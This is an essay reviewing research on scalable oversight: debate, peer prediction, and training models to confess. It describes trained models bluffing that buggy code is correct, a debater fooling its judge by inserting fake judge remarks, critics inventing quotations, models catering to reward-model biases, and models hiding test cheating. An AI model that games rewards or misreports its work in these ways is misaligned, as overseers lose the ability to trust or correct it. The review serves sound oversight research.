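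Repetition can help if the errors are independent. If three copies answer each small question and the majority decides, the error rate per question falls from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent, and the chance that all 32 answers are right rises to 96 percent. Brown-Cohen and Irving used a similar idea, which goes back to John von Neumann, to argue that claims with enough independent evidence have stable arguments under the old definition of stability. They also pointed out that someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and that a human judge may not be able to.

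Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, because they have the same training and often the same instructions. Suppose a shared misreading makes every answer wrong on one question in fifty and causes no errors on the others. All 32 answers are then right 98 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if the errors were independent. But in the other 2 percent, a vote among three copies doesn't correct the error, and their agreement makes the overseer more confident in a false result.

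A shared misperception of the incentive can also push every answer in the same direction. Suppose 32 copies each estimate the cost of one part of a project, and each is wrong by \$2. If each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about \$11. If every copy estimates \$2 too low because it believes that the overseer rewards low estimates, the total is \$64 too low.

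Debaters who share a mistake won't expose it either. An overseer could use two very different models to make shared mistakes less likely, but Irving explained in the discussion with other researchers that the guarantee relies on Alice and Bob having similar abilities and access to the same rules of thumb. If Alice is much stronger, or just very different, she may be able to take the argument through steps that Bob can't follow, and he may then miss her lies.

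## Does training turn a protocol's incentive into honest behaviour?

The debate theorems apply to debaters that already play close to their best strategies, and a developer has to train models to play that way. Reward can shape a model's reports in two ways. First, reinforcement makes whatever scored well more likely, whether or not the model believes it is being scored. Second, the model may form beliefs about how its developers reward it, based on its training data or instructions, and then choose the answer it expects to score best.

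Misperceived incentives affect behaviour through the second route, because reinforcement uses the real scores. Reinforcement can still fail if the model never tries the honest answer, tries it too clumsily to score well, or receives scores too noisy to learn from. An overseer who finds a trained model misreporting needs to know whether a false belief or one of these learning failures is responsible. Correcting what the model believes about the reward could fix a false belief, but it won't help a model that can't yet do what is rewarded.

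### What training has to achieve

Buhl and colleagues' safety case considers an AI research agent that works for perhaps twelve hours in a sealed data centre and then sends out something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, that in such an equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, that this share stays small once the agent is deployed, and that so few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

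Training gives direct evidence only of a local equilibrium. When rewards stop rising, small changes to the models no longer increase them, but a very different policy might still earn more.

The fourth claim allows the agent to be imperfect. Suppose it takes 500 actions in a session and training has cut its error rate to 1 percent, so about five actions are bad. Buhl and colleagues treat those five as if an agent bent on sabotage had picked them to work together. The developer can tolerate them only if faking a result would take more than five. As a further check, a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques.

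### A prover that hardly changed

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. They took multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words and had two models debate whether a given answer was right. Both started as copies of a very small language model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

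Guan and Hou replaced the human judge with stronger commercial models, which labelled subclaims true or false by majority vote over several checks. After every round of debates, they trained the estimator to lower its Brier loss against these labels. After every fifth round, they also used reinforcement learning to train the prover to reach correct answers and to find subclaims where the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

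Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. The larger versions did no better. In one debate that Guan and Hou print, the 3-billion-parameter prover offered subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 percent throughout, even though its prompt contained the passage.

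Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, and call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". But they also list limitations that suggest otherwise, including small models, shallow debates, little computing power and no direct training in how to write good subclaims. If the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, as they also report, the prover never faced the incentive that the theorem describes.

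The training was also very short. Guan and Hou ran at most 100 rounds with the smallest model, so its prover received about 20 updates, each with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A prover trained this way would probably change little under any incentive. The game also differed from the theorem's, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Their estimator learned from the labels, and its training did not depend on the prover's reward.

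Guan and Hou mention in their abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything. The experiment shows that small models with brief training can't play this game, but leaves open whether capable ones could. It also gives some support to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal to judge training by the prover's average payoff, because a developer who looked at this prover's reward would have known not to rely on its answers.

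Guan and Hou are probably right on their broader point, that a good equilibrium may exist without training ever reaching it, but a different experiment supports it better.

### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. No test can confirm that a function is correct, so under a test-based reward the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug. One of their functions should compute a term of an arithmetic progression but contains $n-2$ where it should have $n-1$. Calling it correct is a bluff, which their set-up always rewards.

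Suppose the bluff pays 0.8 and a working counterexample pays 1. A model that always found a working counterexample would do best by reporting the bug. But if only 70 percent of its counterexamples work, reporting the bug earns 0.7 on average and bluffing earns 0.8. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It therefore favours the bluff, although the best policy under these rules is honest. In general, if a bluff pays $b$, a working counterexample pays $r$, and a share $p$ of the model's counterexamples work, honesty should survive when

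$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, which covered logic puzzles, two code models, and school mathematics with a reward for saying "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most a fifth of the cases where a bluff was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

When the ratio was slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. An experiment compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's reward rose as the model got better. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. Honesty collapsed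 in all four runs with the lottery.

Bluffing earned these models more reward at their level of skill, so they didn't need a false belief about the reward to start doing it. They also hadn't forgotten the answer. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a puzzle's answer from the model's internal activity. On the easier puzzles, the probe could still identify the correct answer after honesty had collapsed.

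The simple rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and earns its reward, and strengthening that answer there also strengthens it on buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate, weighted towards the cases where the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the cases where the unchecked verdict is right. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on one verdict in those cases. In runs just above the threshold, honesty therefore falls before it recovers, and on code it falls almost to zero. A developer who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that the incentive had failed.

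Rewarding honest verdicts much more heavily isn't a safe remedy, because the same spillover works in reverse. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a high ratio and lowering it after the model's skill had improved worked better. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at a ratio of 0.92, while the same base model trained at 0.92 from the start was at most 47 percent honest after 160 steps. A model's honesty under one set of rules can therefore depend on the rules it trained under before.

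### Debaters that learn to win

Early work on debate between language models mostly optimised the arguments without training the debaters. In 2024, Khan and co-authors found that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did, and that the advantage grew as the debaters improved. The same year, Kenton and co-authors found much the same on reading questions but couldn't reproduce the result on other kinds of task.

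In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about short stories that the judge could read only in quoted passages. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. After training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. When they instead trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge, accuracy did not improve.

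After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with another judge, which was much less true of the consultants. This suggests that having an opponent led the debaters to rely more on evidence and less on tricks that worked on one judge.

The opponents' replies seem to have mattered little, though. The judge was right 77 percent of the time in debates and 75 percent of the time when it read two speeches whose writers hadn't seen each other's arguments. The theory relies on refutation to make lying a losing strategy, so this experiment tests it only weakly. The debaters' arguments became more useful to the judge, but the experiment can't show that training made the debaters honest, because one of them always had to defend a wrong answer.

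Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the debater choose its own answer. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In each debate, Alice wrote a solution and her opponent, Bob, critiqued it. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. In debate training, they used the answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained Alice alone with the same judge, and in another run rewarded her directly for matching the key.

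| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge solved 66.7 percent of these problems, so the model overtook it under all three rewards. Debate closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between the lone solver and the answer key. Its accuracy also lasted, which matters more in practice. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. Her reward rose because she had learned to fool the judge by inserting fake remarks from the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90 percent of her solutions.

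This is the best evidence so far that a debate incentive can still work after models are trained on it, but it is more about whether Alice's answers were correct than whether anyone was honest. Bob did not become honest. He earned whatever Alice lost, so when her solution was right he could gain only by persuading the judge that it was wrong. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he had learned to quibble over the wording of problems. The rules did reward him for attacking correct solutions, so he was not misperceiving his incentive.

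Debate also needed extra rules to work. In early runs without word limits, Bob won almost every time with long critiques that impressed the judge, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think debate training without such limits leads to fooling the judge by default, although short critiques may leave no room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by cutting back its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and often fooled the judge with them. Letting Alice reply almost restored her accuracy.

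Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment from 2026 by Wells and co-authors, in which solutions also became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They say the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and co-authors to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes using several judges, since a diverse panel may be harder to exploit than one judge.

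Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled. They paired Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob with earlier and later versions of Alice. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40 percent, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies in response to each other. Buhl and colleagues would accept this kind of evidence for a local equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a better equilibrium.

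Another of their tests suggests that Bob, the critic, could have done more. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained him with the answer key, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The judge was hard to convince, so Bob learned little about telling the truth from a reward that depended on the judge.

A developer might be able to spot this problem before training. Without training any models, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well weak judges labelled answers to coding and logic problems. A critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was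 no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had given its critique.

Where the critic helped, the gain came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, each wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to give more like it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule.

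### Acting on a belief about the reward

Reinforcement can explain all of these results even if the model has no beliefs about reward. The second route is harder to observe, because a model that acts on a correct belief usually behaves like one that training has shaped directly. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to give the model a belief about rewards it has never received.

In 2025, Marks and co-authors trained a model on documents that described biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model then catered to those biases, including some that it had never been rewarded for catering to. Reinforcement can't explain those cases, so the model appears to have acted on what it had read. If the documents had described a bias that didn't exist, such a model would presumably have catered to that too, and so misreported because it misperceived its incentive.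 Because the researchers gave the model these beliefs deliberately, the experiment shows that a trained model can act on beliefs about what is rewarded, but not how often ordinary training leads to this. Turner, who thinks models don't seek reward by default, allows for exceptions of this kind.

Training can sometimes override a false account of the reward. Kenton and colleagues gave some versions of Bob an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but they rewarded him only when the judge rejected Alice's solution. After training, these versions behaved just like those prompted to argue against Alice. Prompted debaters can change sides because of a sentence about the judge, but here thousands of real scores had more effect than the prompt.

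Kenton and colleagues saw the same result when they told Alice to give wrong answers. She complied at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. As training went on, she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about its usual level. But when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, training didn't correct him, because the judge accepted the errors he invented and they kept earning rewards.

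Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned. Reinforcement can also correct a belief only if training includes situations where acting on that belief lowers the score. A model that wrongly expects the overseer to punish bad news about a rare kind of failure could keep that expectation however much it is trained on other matters. Exploration hacking would make this worse, because a model that avoids trying honest answers gets no reward signal from them.

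### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Debate depends on a judge who can follow the arguments. Peer prediction replaces the judge's opinion with a measure of how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to train and evaluate language models. A source model and a target model answer the same question, and a third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's. The source earns

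$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 25 percent chance beforehand. If the source's answer raises that to 60 percent, the source earns 0.88. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10 percent, the source loses 0.92.

Code reviewers who are rewarded for matching verdicts can get the reward by approving everything. Under peer prediction, approving everything would earn them no reward, because an expert who already expects approval learns nothing from seeing it. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

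This is still an equilibrium guarantee, so a model needs to expect the others to be honest. Another equilibrium might give exactly the same reward. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew it, the models' answers would predict each other just as well. Qiu and colleagues leave the problem of collusion open.

They also prove a version for models with different starting beliefs, which requires many participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers and the relevant probabilities can each differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. By their formula, about 1,500 participants and as many experts are enough to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Fewer may well be enough in practice, because the formula doesn't give the minimum.

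The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the opinions of a judge about fifty times the expert's size.

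The experiment is good evidence that peer-prediction scores can identify truthful answers, but weaker evidence about whether models respond to the incentive. Only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive, so truthful answers were common and predicted the others well. The participants also weren't adapting to the scores while Qiu and colleagues collected the answers. A harder test would start with mostly deceptive models and let them all learn together, since a shared lie might then become the best predictor of the other models' answers.

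Qiu and colleagues expect their guarantee to work whether a model learns honesty because training reinforces high-scoring answers or arrives at honesty by reasoning about how to score highly. Their experiment tests only the first case. In the second, the model would have to understand a scoring rule much less familiar than a second-price auction. If it mistook the rule for a reward for agreement, it would have reason to give the most popular answer.

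### Paying separately for an honest account

An approval bonus can distort a forecast, so Lovén and colleagues would have a separate critic make the forecast. OpenAI has tried to separate the two rewards within one model. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), its researchers trained models in 2025 to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of task performance. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

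Suppose a coding model passes its tests by cheating and earns a reward of 1 for the task. If confessing cancels that reward but earns 1 for honesty, the model ends up with 1 whether or not it confesses. If the two rewards are separate, it gets 2 for confessing and 1 for hiding the cheating. Separate rewards therefore give the model a reason to report cheating but not to avoid it, since it keeps the task reward either way. They also require a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one.

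A model that fails to confess to cheating may be hiding what it knows, or it may have misunderstood what the task allowed and sincerely report that all went well. Neither explanation is easy to rule out. By the definition used for forecasters, the confused model's report is honest because it states what the model believes, even though the belief is mistaken. More reward for honesty might reduce concealment, but a confused model needs to understand the task better.

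Separate rewards help by the second route only if the model believes they are separate. A model that expects to lose the task reward if it confesses has misperceived the incentive and may hide what it did. A more capable model might reason that developers will use its confessions to close the loophole in later training. That belief would be correct, and no change to the current reward would remove the consequence.

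Some newer methods rely less on the model's view of its reward. In self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-and-answer tasks, and the models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals when questioned. The training had not rewarded anything about hidden goals, so this looks more like a general habit of owning up than a response to a particular reward.

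*Split Personality Training* goes further and puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers keep off while the main model works and switch on for the report. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights the model uses for the task. The main model can still affect the report through what it writes, so a model that knew about the reporter could try to mislead it.
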